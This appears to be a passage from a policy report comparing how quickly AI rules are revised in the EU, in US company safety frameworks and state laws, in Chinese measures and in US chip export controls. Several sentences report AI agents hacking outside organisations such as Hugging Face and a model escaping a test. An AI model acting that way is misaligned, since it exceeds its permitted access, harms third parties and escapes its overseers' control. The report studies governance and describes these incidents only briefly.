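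The European Commission cannot change the bans by delegated act, so the annual review can at most lead it to propose a law. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) was the first such review. The Commission consulted the member states in May and June 2025 and published the report on 20 May 2026. Most states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. They argued that the bans had applied only since February 2025, that nobody was enforcing them yet, and that there was little evidence to judge them by. One state suggested a ban on AI systems intended for developing or spreading malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the danger well enough and marked the idea for further monitoring.

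By the time the report appeared, Parliament and the Council, which it was meant to inform, had already agreed to add two bans to the list. The states reason that officials should have experience of a rule before they revise it, but every postponement of the rule also delays that experience, while the technology keeps changing.

The European Commission's *Article 112*, the official text of the review clause, sets the timetable for the broader reviews. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether supervision works. A review of the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a dedicated agency, is due a year later, and an assessment of enforcement is due by August 2031. In the ageing model, a rule reset every four years needs a safety margin of about 11 doublings at METR's pace. The Commission may propose amendments to any part of the Act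 sooner, but it is not required to.

The code of practice supplements the statute and is much easier to revise. The Commission released it in July 2025, with parts on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had warned that companies that did not sign could face more scrutiny. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

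In 2026 Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes through an implementing act. They reasoned that a code has limited legal effect and that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The change removes a possible step from future revisions, but the code's influence remains limited because a developer that dislikes a new version can decline to sign and show compliance some other way. The EU has supplemented a strict law that is slow to change with a lenient code that can be revised quickly, but the code cannot create duties that the law lacks.

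### The compute threshold and what it leaves out

Under the Act, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer must then assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, combined with an ability to generate language, helps to decide which models are general-purpose, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Commission set the lower figure in guidelines, so it can change that figure without waiting for anyone's objections.

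A threshold of this kind lets regulators pick out a few powerful models without testing every model on the market. Its weakness is that it leaves out the computation a model uses after release to answer requests, known as inference, which also improves an AI system. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes the Act's explanation that the total covers work to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

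Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, would perform like a model at the threshold if it used about 27 times the usual computation on each answer. At 10,000 times the usual amount, it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. The research behind the rule gives a range of about threefold to tenfold, so the 27 could be as low as ten or as high as a hundred.

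This has limits. Ord notes that many methods stop yielding gains at some point however much computation a user adds, although developers were quickly pushing that point back. One OpenAI model used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. The gains are also largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Hacking, one of the risks the threshold is supposed to catch, is probably another such area, since a computer can check whether a break-in worked.

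Ord was writing when reports suggested that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains. Figures Cotra and Denain analysed in 2026 suggest the opposite for pre-training since then, so the leading companies' newest models are probably far above 10^25 FLOP. The gap matters more for smaller developers and for models just under the threshold. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including using more computation when answering. *Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, adds three other ways to get strong capabilities below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, and enlarging a model after training. It finds that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to inference.

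The Commission can revise the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, but revising it more often would not settle whether to raise or lower it. As computation gets cheaper, models that are no longer near the frontier cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically, and notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. Meanwhile, heavier use of inference makes models below the current threshold more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it.

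Ord considers a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of inference, but concedes that it would be more complicated and less clear-cut. A threshold that counted inference itself would be even harder, because the total depends on how each customer uses the model, and the current approach regulates dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses.

The Commission can make an exception to the threshold by deciding that a model below it is as capable, or has as much impact, as those above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this power covers ESM3, a protein-design model whose training took about 10^24 FLOP. Such decisions can be based on capability rather than computation, but officials must first notice the model. Developers report their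 own compute figures, and the panel of 60 experts held its first meeting only shortly before August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force.

### The first amendment: eight months from proposal to law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first amendment to the Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its passage. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators missed an expected deal in late April because they disagreed about AI in products that EU safety law already covers, but they reached one on 7 May. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, and the Council did so on 29 June. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

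Its largest effect was to postpone those duties. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Other changes loosened the Act. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. AI in machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act's high-risk rules and will be covered later by requirements under machinery law. National authorities also got another year to open regulatory sandboxes.

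Parliament and the Council tightened the Act too. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems for making realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and systems for making child sexual abuse material. The ban extends to a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the provider has no adequate safeguards. In explaining the ban, Parliament and the Council say safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. Providers therefore have to improve their safeguards as the state of the art advances, without any amendment to the law. The compute threshold is a fixed number, so it doesn't adjust in this way.

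The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, nearly five times as long as the amendment. Some of the difference is because moving a date takes less drafting than designing a new system of regulation. The approaching August deadline also helped by putting pressure on both institutions to finish, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) observed in the spring. If they had failed, companies would have faced duties that both institutions thought unready.

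The amendment is mixed evidence for Schrepel's claim about adoption. The text could still be changed after adoption: within about two years, legislators had changed the Act's bans, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and given the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, more to supervise. But they kept the categories based on purpose and the chapter on general-purpose models, so nobody has yet tried to redesign the adopted Act on the scale that ChatGPT required.

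Parliament added the new bans during the negotiations; they were not in the Commission's proposal, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Parliament had added the chapter on general-purpose models in much the same way. Both times, a bill was already pending when a new problem became pressing, so members could add a remedy to it. When no bill is pending, they have to wait for the Commission to propose one. In November 2022, having a pending bill probably mattered more than not yet having adopted the Act. If the Act had passed earlier, the EU could still have written a separate law on general-purpose models, but it would have had to start from a new proposal.

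### Why the revision mostly postponed duties

The official reason for the delay is late preparation. The rules for high-risk systems require qualities such as accuracy and robustness without specifying how much, so companies rely on technical standards to know what will satisfy them. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The standards were late, and so were many of the national bodies that would assess products. The European Parliament and Council conclude that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification, and say the changes do not reduce protection.

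*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, which found that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervision by March 2026. The deadline was August 2025. Faster legislation does not shorten this compliance stage of regulatory lag, and in this case quick legislation lengthened it.

The final text fits this explanation less well than the Commission's first proposal did. The Commission wanted the duties for stand-alone systems to begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the start at 2 December 2027. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will not begin sooner if the standards are ready early.

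Pressure from companies and politicians in Europe and the United States may explain the willingness to wait. Mario Draghi, the Italian economist and former prime minister, had called for a pause because he thought the EU was moving too fast without understanding the drawbacks. Pressure is hard to separate from good reasons here, since a company that dislikes a duty can also be right that the standards for it are missing. The outcome was mixed for industry. The legislators added the bans and, as Lewis Silkin reports, rejected the Commission's plan to relax the test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

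Some of the changes do correct errors. The European Parliament and Council found that the old definition of a safety component could treat too many systems as high-risk, so they excluded systems that only assist users, improve efficiency or add convenience. They also dropped the stricter staff-training duty after companies reported that it suited some of them badly. But these lessons came from consultations and preparations to comply. Nobody could have learned from the effects of the high-risk duties, because those duties had never applied. Late standards therefore seem to be the best explanation for the postponement, and errors in the law seem to explain several of the smaller changes. Pressure probably made both easier to agree on.

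Supporters of the delay can argue that a duty without standards or assessors costs companies money and protects few people. The duties remain largely as they were, and Lewis Silkin advises companies to keep preparing despite the new dates. Critics object first to the length of the wait. If the new date holds, the duties for stand-alone systems will begin 79 months after the Commission proposed them.

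The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Further units of the same model are exempt too. Each month of postponement therefore exempts more systems. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, and software that developers rework often may lose the exemption quickly. But a recruitment tool that a private company leaves largely unchanged could keep it for years.

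Schrepel criticises the pause for a different reason. He had warned in The Regulatory Review in 2025 that delaying rigid rules leaves them rigid. He wanted the Act to include the kind of triggers he looks for in his index, such as a set level of reported incidents or of small companies' compliance costs. The amendment contains none. Such triggers would have helped with the safety-component definition, where the cost was visible in advance, but they might have done little about the missing standards, which everyone could already see were late.

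### Enforcement so far

The postponement did not apply to the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models for testing, and order developers to correct problems. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement of the bans began on the same day and is divided between the AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor.

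The unit that evaluates models is small for its work. It had 36 people on the eve of enforcement, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Parliament and the Council used the amendment to call for adequate resources and enough permanent experts. How strict the Act is towards the largest developers depends on that unit as much as on the text. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes channels that the AI Office has opened for complaints and whistleblowers. These may help the office notice problems that developers don't report.

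The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects developers to have their documents ready.

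National enforcement may be less even. Before the duties on general-purpose models began, an expert told Euronews that some member states might be more willing than others to enforce the bans, with the same fragmentation that has troubled EU data protection law. The AI Office's first hard case came in October, when it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

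## Voluntary AI commitments and company safety frameworks in the United States

The United States has no federal statute for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Several bills are before Congress, but President Trump opposes legislation. In September 2026, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse. The proposals in an earlier House report had not become law when House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made them obsolete.

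The administration relies on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The signatories promised to adopt internal controls over their models, empower staff to oversee them, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress.

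The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on a schedule with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the full schedule.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical safeguards |
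| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum in-house standards for those safeguards into effect and, if possible, have independent directors meet to check compliance |

This is much faster than legislation. The companies have about four months from signing the accord to put minimum standards in place, while the objection period for a single EU delegated act can last six. But the demands are light. The standards are internal, the board meeting is only an aim, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

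A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and might therefore act against a false public promise. Justice Department guidance of 3 December adds some indirect pressure. Prosecutors will use it to assess compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Weak controls could count against a company already under investigation, but the guidance does not make the accord enforceable.

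The government is also trying to notice problems sooner. A June 2026 executive order, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, provides for classified benchmarks for AI models. The administration also has a framework for reviewing frontier models, but had not published it by September, when a group of organisations asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They argued that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules. Without the text, outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is or whether a later version has weakened it.

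### How often companies have revised their frameworks

The accord leaves most of the detail to the companies, several of which had already published safety frameworks that tie specific safeguards to levels of capability. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. The third level, for example, requires Anthropic to protect models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

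Anthropic can change the policy with very little procedure. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the log in which the company records every change.

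| Version | Days since the last | What prompted it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | 392 | A year's experience with the first version | Mixed: a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but less frequent tests and fewer fixed requirements |
| 2.1, March 2025 | 167 | Doubt about which capabilities needed more than the third level of safeguards | Mixed: a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
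| 2.2, May 2025 | 44 | Anthropic's view that theft by insiders added little to the risks concerned | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | 286 | Concern that rivals with weak safeguards would set the pace | Loosened the central promise; added regular risk reports and public goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | 37 | Readers' questions about the wording | Mostly clarified |
| 3.2, April 2026 | 27 | None stated | Tightened: more power for the trust over outside reviews |
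| 3.3, May 2026 | 27 | A weapons threshold that fitted the threat poorly | Mostly reorganised |
| 3.4, July 2026 | 43 | Trouble defining a threshold, and the company's growth | Mixed: Anthropic must disclose redactions, but fewer staff see the full risk reports |

The average interval is 128 days, almost the same as METR's estimate that AI task length doubles every 131 days. All eight revisions came between the EU AI Act's entry into force in August 2024 and that of its first amendment in July 2026.

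The average makes the company look somewhat faster than it is, because most of the recent revisions were small. The two overhauls, versions 2.0 and 3.0, came 13 months after the first version and 16 months after that. At METR's pace, AI task length doubled three times in the first period and nearly four times in the second. Intervals also measure how often a company changed its text, not how quickly it responded to a reason for changing it. Version 3.1 gives a better measure of iteration speed. Readers pointed out unclear wording after 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had corrected it by 2 April. The EU took eight months from proposal to law to pass an amendment that corrected its definition of a safety component, among other changes.

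OpenAI took longer to make its first revision. It published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it 16 months later, in April 2025, saying the new version focused more sharply on the most severe risks. OpenAI added a requirement for reports on whether its safeguards were sufficient, but it cut the number of risk levels from four to two and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

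### Correcting guesses or escaping promises

Defenders of easy revision argue that the early commitments were guesses, made before anyone had tried to keep them. Anthropic, for example, changed three requirements in the first year of its safety policy. The original policy required tests to detect a dangerous capability while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from it. In the ageing model, this is a safety margin of about two and a half doublings. Anthropic dropped the figure because its tests could not support that much precision. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because staff were repeating evaluations when they could have been improving them. It also decided that an early form of a model's ability to survive and copy itself online, which would have triggered stricter safeguards, did not justify them. A statute would have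 kept all three requirements in force until a legislature amended them.

Those three corrections, however, all made the policy less demanding. If the first commitments were honest guesses, some should have turned out too weak as well. The same revision addressed one such weakness by adding a threshold for AI research, so the company has not only removed burdens. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a change corrects a mistake or just suits the company. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Its explanation that the extra time improved the tests is plausible, but it also responded to the missed deadline by doubling the time allowed.

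The timing of version 2.2 gives critics a better case. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, which it considered more likely than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. That may be right, but the company concluded this just before it would have had to meet the stricter standard.

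#### The promise to stop

The most important change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised that, regardless of what anyone else did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

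Version 3.0 divided Anthropic's safety policy into plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it writes that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations. It will delay if it has a clear lead and no rival will soon catch up. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all its relevant rivals can show their own models are safe, but only until it matches them. The policy promises no delay in a close race against companies with weak safeguards, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

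The company argues that one developer's pause does not reduce the total risk if the others carry on. The least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. GovAI values a company's honesty about what it can do alone, but worries that other developers will weaken their own frameworks in response. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made some of its requirements depend on what rivals do. If each company lowers its standards when another does, all of them will tend to fall to the level of the weakest framework.

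Anthropic revised the promise before the situation it feared had arisen, so no new evidence about rivals forced the change. But two weeks before the revision, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. This partly fits the critics' account that Anthropic dropped the promise as it became harder to keep. However, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a detailed case about the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own, and it published a report on sabotage risk anyway.

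Later events also complicate the criticism. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI had also paused some of its training earlier in the year. Companies can therefore take expensive precautions without a binding promise. But a competitor, customer or government cannot plan around a pause that the company may end whenever it likes. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's condition of time-consistency, whoever sets a limit must still want to keep it once the technology has advanced. A company under commercial pressure has more reason to abandon its limit than the public-spirited regulator in their model.

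For early and irreversible harm, the model of how rules age implies that it is better to have a safety margin in place before capabilities jump. A framework can provide that margin only if the company keeps to it during the jump, when rivals are probably advancing too. The February revision removed the assurance that the company would do so in the case where it would matter most. The company could restore the promise within weeks by revising the framework again, but no one outside the company can make it do so.

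#### Outside review

Anthropic quickly tightened its framework's rules on outside review. Since version 3.0, the company has had to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, so the company is judging its own work. Version 3.2, released 64 days after version 3.0, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of any report and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and are to comment within 30 days. When a review is public, they can criticise the company freely as long as they do not disclose confidential information.

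This is a real constraint, because the people who want to release a model no longer have sole control over who examines the case for it. But it is limited. Unless the trust asks for one, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

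Anthropic has revised the definition of that threshold twice since version 3.0. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and the doubling plausibly comes largely from automated research. AI that only keeps progress from slowing down does not count. The company says the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and admits that this has been hard to define. Each change to the definition also changes when outside review becomes compulsory, so a company can loosen a commitment by redefining its terms while leaving the main text the same.

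Alongside the policy, Anthropic keeps a list of safety goals that it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. The company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Few laws limit the direction of revision in this way. The first results are encouraging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The target, which Anthropic both set and assessed itself, was to do at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme for such discoveries.

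Critics of voluntary rules want legal duties. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Anthropic partly agrees, and its policy recommends that third parties, ideally under coordinated national laws, decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

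### State laws that enforce the companies' own promises

California has gone furthest in giving the frameworks legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least yearly. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. All developers covered by the act must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

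SB 53 lets companies decide most of what they promise. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. The company must therefore keep a promise for as long as it remains in the framework. This addresses the critics' complaint that a company could quietly ignore its own framework. It does little about their other complaint, because the company can still weaken the framework openly.

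SB 53 does not seem to have slowed revision. Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy three times in the 27 months before the law took effect and five times in the six months or so afterwards. But Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents and keeps its own broader definition of catastrophic risk in the policy. It can therefore keep revising the policy quickly without changing the documents it prepares for the state, but this also means that its best-known promises may not be the ones a court would enforce. An early test may come from a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its AI hacked the company Hugging Face. Duball reports that the plaintiffs cite SB 53 in arguing that the system's autonomy is no defence.

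SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This shortens the time it takes to notice an outdated definition, but the legislature still has to pass a bill to change one. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its compute threshold by delegated act.

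New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. These reports give legislators a regular occasion to reconsider the law, including whom it covers. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the changes brought it closer to California's law. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. As in the EU, legislators loosened the law before any company had to comply with it.

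## Binding rules revised quickly: Chinese AI measures and American chip export controls

China and the United States have changed binding AI rules almost as easily as companies revise their own safety frameworks. China's internet regulator has brought five sets of AI measures into effect since 2022, and the US government has made at least eight major changes to its controls on AI chip exports in about the same period. Both governments can stop a company from selling a product, and they gained much of their speed by skipping steps that protect the people and companies they regulate.

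### China: a new measure for each new product

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has regulated AI one type of product at a time, sometimes together with other ministries.

| Subject | Main demands | Draft | In effect | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Register influential algorithms; let users switch off personalised recommendations | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
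| Synthetic media | Label altered images, audio and video; obtain consent before editing a person's face or voice | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI | Assess security before launch; control training data and output | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Content labelling | Add visible labels and hidden markers to AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
| Companion AI | Detect distress and dependency; limit excessive use | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |

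The average is about eight months, no faster than the EU's first amendment to its AI Act. But that amendment mostly moved dates, while each Chinese measure created new duties.

China's synthetic media rules took effect six weeks after ChatGPT's release. They already covered text and dialogue, but they were written mainly with deepfakes in mind and included little about how companies should train a model. China's generative AI measures filled that gap eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, while the EU's equivalent duties took 32 months.

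Chinese officials can move this quickly because they use ministry "measures", which an agency can adopt without a vote in the legislature. Measures rank below both the statutes passed by the national legislature and the regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. They must implement a higher law, and on their own authority they can impose little more than warnings and limited fines. The CAC therefore bases its measures on existing statutes, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information, which carry heavier penalties. The word "interim" in the title of the generative AI measures signals that officials expect to revise them, but it does not make the duties optional or give them an expiry date.

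Chinese statutes take much longer to revise. The CAC proposed amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in September 2022, and the amended law, which includes a new article on AI, took effect in January 2026. The process took 39 months, as long as the EU AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. China's speed on AI seems to come more from leaving most of the detail to agencies than from its political system as a whole.

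The measures are also narrow, which makes them easier to write, and each one can reuse tools from the last. For example, the algorithm register that the CAC created for recommendation systems now also covers chatbots and companion services. The weakness is that a new type of product has no specific rules until officials notice it and write some. The companion AI measures came after such services already had many users.

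#### How a draft became milder

China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. No developer could have guaranteed this for billions of pages of internet text. The final version, issued three months later, requires companies only to take effective measures to improve the data in those respects.

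Officials softened other provisions too. The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, while the final text requires them to correct the problem but sets no deadline. The final text also exempts systems that companies develop or use without offering them to the public in mainland China. The CAC had written the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final measures, including the science and industry ministries, which have reasons to protect developers. Consultation therefore made a difference even on a four-month timetable, though it is hard to tell from outside how much of the change came from public comments and how much from other parts of the government.

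#### What the speed costs

The public had one month to comment on that draft. The final text took effect about a month after it was published, whereas companies had a year to prepare for the EU's duties on general-purpose models. Later Chinese measures have allowed more time. The CAC published the labelling rules almost six months before they took effect, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) dates publication of the companion AI measures to April, about three months before their effective date.

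The wording also reduces legal certainty. 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, reports that companion services may not produce content that harms China's "honour and interests" or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The measures also prohibit excessive flattery of users and emotional manipulation. Terms this broad rarely need revision because officials can reinterpret them to fit new cases. But companies can't be sure in advance what the terms cover, and users who want to criticise the government have no protection from them.

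Chinese officials face few checks when they revise AI rules. Courts cannot strike down a ministry's measures, and no independent legislature can repeal them. The state can use the same powers to act quickly against manipulative chatbots and political speech. A democracy that wanted to match this speed would have to decide which of its own checks to give up, and some of those checks exist to stop governments from restricting political speech.

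#### Compliance and outcomes

Companies seem to comply. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes tougher enforcement in 2026, driven by the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

Companies responded most clearly before the companion AI measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, but not to customer service, education and other task-oriented uses. Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and intervene when someone shows extreme distress. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), major platforms including Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended their AI agent features around the time the measures took effect. Rossiyskaya Gazeta had reported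 a week earlier that the largest developers were switching off their AI characters.

This shows that the measures are strict in practice, but not that they help. Some users will have lost a harmful product and others a useful one. Xinhua, a state news agency, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. Repeating the survey could show whether dependency fell. But registrations and suspended features are much easier to count, so a regulator that revises its rules quickly may base the changes on evidence of compliance when it needs evidence of harm.

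The companion measures also provide for AI sandboxes. Fan Kefeng, of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told 郭 that providers should use them to test new products while the authorities keep improving the rules. If officials published the results, sandboxes could supply some of the missing evidence.

### Chip controls and the chip just below the limit

American chip controls are easier to assess because they set published numerical limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced them in October 2022 to limit China's ability to train advanced AI. An exporter needed a licence for any chip that reached two limits at once, and BIS would refuse licences for China by default.

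The first limit was 4,800 for processing power, which the rule measured as a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's connections to other chips, which matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

The A100, a chip from the leading AI chip designer, Nvidia, reached both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections carry 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing power, but its connections carried only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence.

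In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. It kept the limit of 4,800, now expressed as total processing performance (TPP), and added a density measure, which divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres (826 for the A800). The density measure stops designers from avoiding the limit by splitting the same processing power between several smaller chips.

| A800 | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
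|---|---|---|
| Processing: 312 × 16 = 4,992 | Over the limit of 4,800 | Over the limit of 4,800 |
| Connections: 400 GB/s | Under the limit of 600 | Not tested |
| Density: 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | Not tested | Over the limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 |
| Licence needed? | No, because a chip had to reach both limits | Yes, and either result would be enough |

The first gap therefore stayed open for about 12 months. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The new rule probably came in time to stop much of the 2024 order, but too late to stop the 2023 one. Nvidia had also sold the H800, a more powerful chip with similarly reduced connSpeeds. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s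 and released it in December 2024, 14 months after BIS had closed the gap. Because chips last for years, the effects of a year's delay in revising the rule last longer than a year.

Nvidia adapted to the second test as quickly as to the first. Within weeks, there were reports of a new chip for China, the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. That is just over 1% below 2,400, above which it would have needed a licence even at a fairly low density. Its density of about 2.9 was also below the 3.2 at which less powerful chips needed a licence. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* simulated this kind of clustering at a legal boundary.

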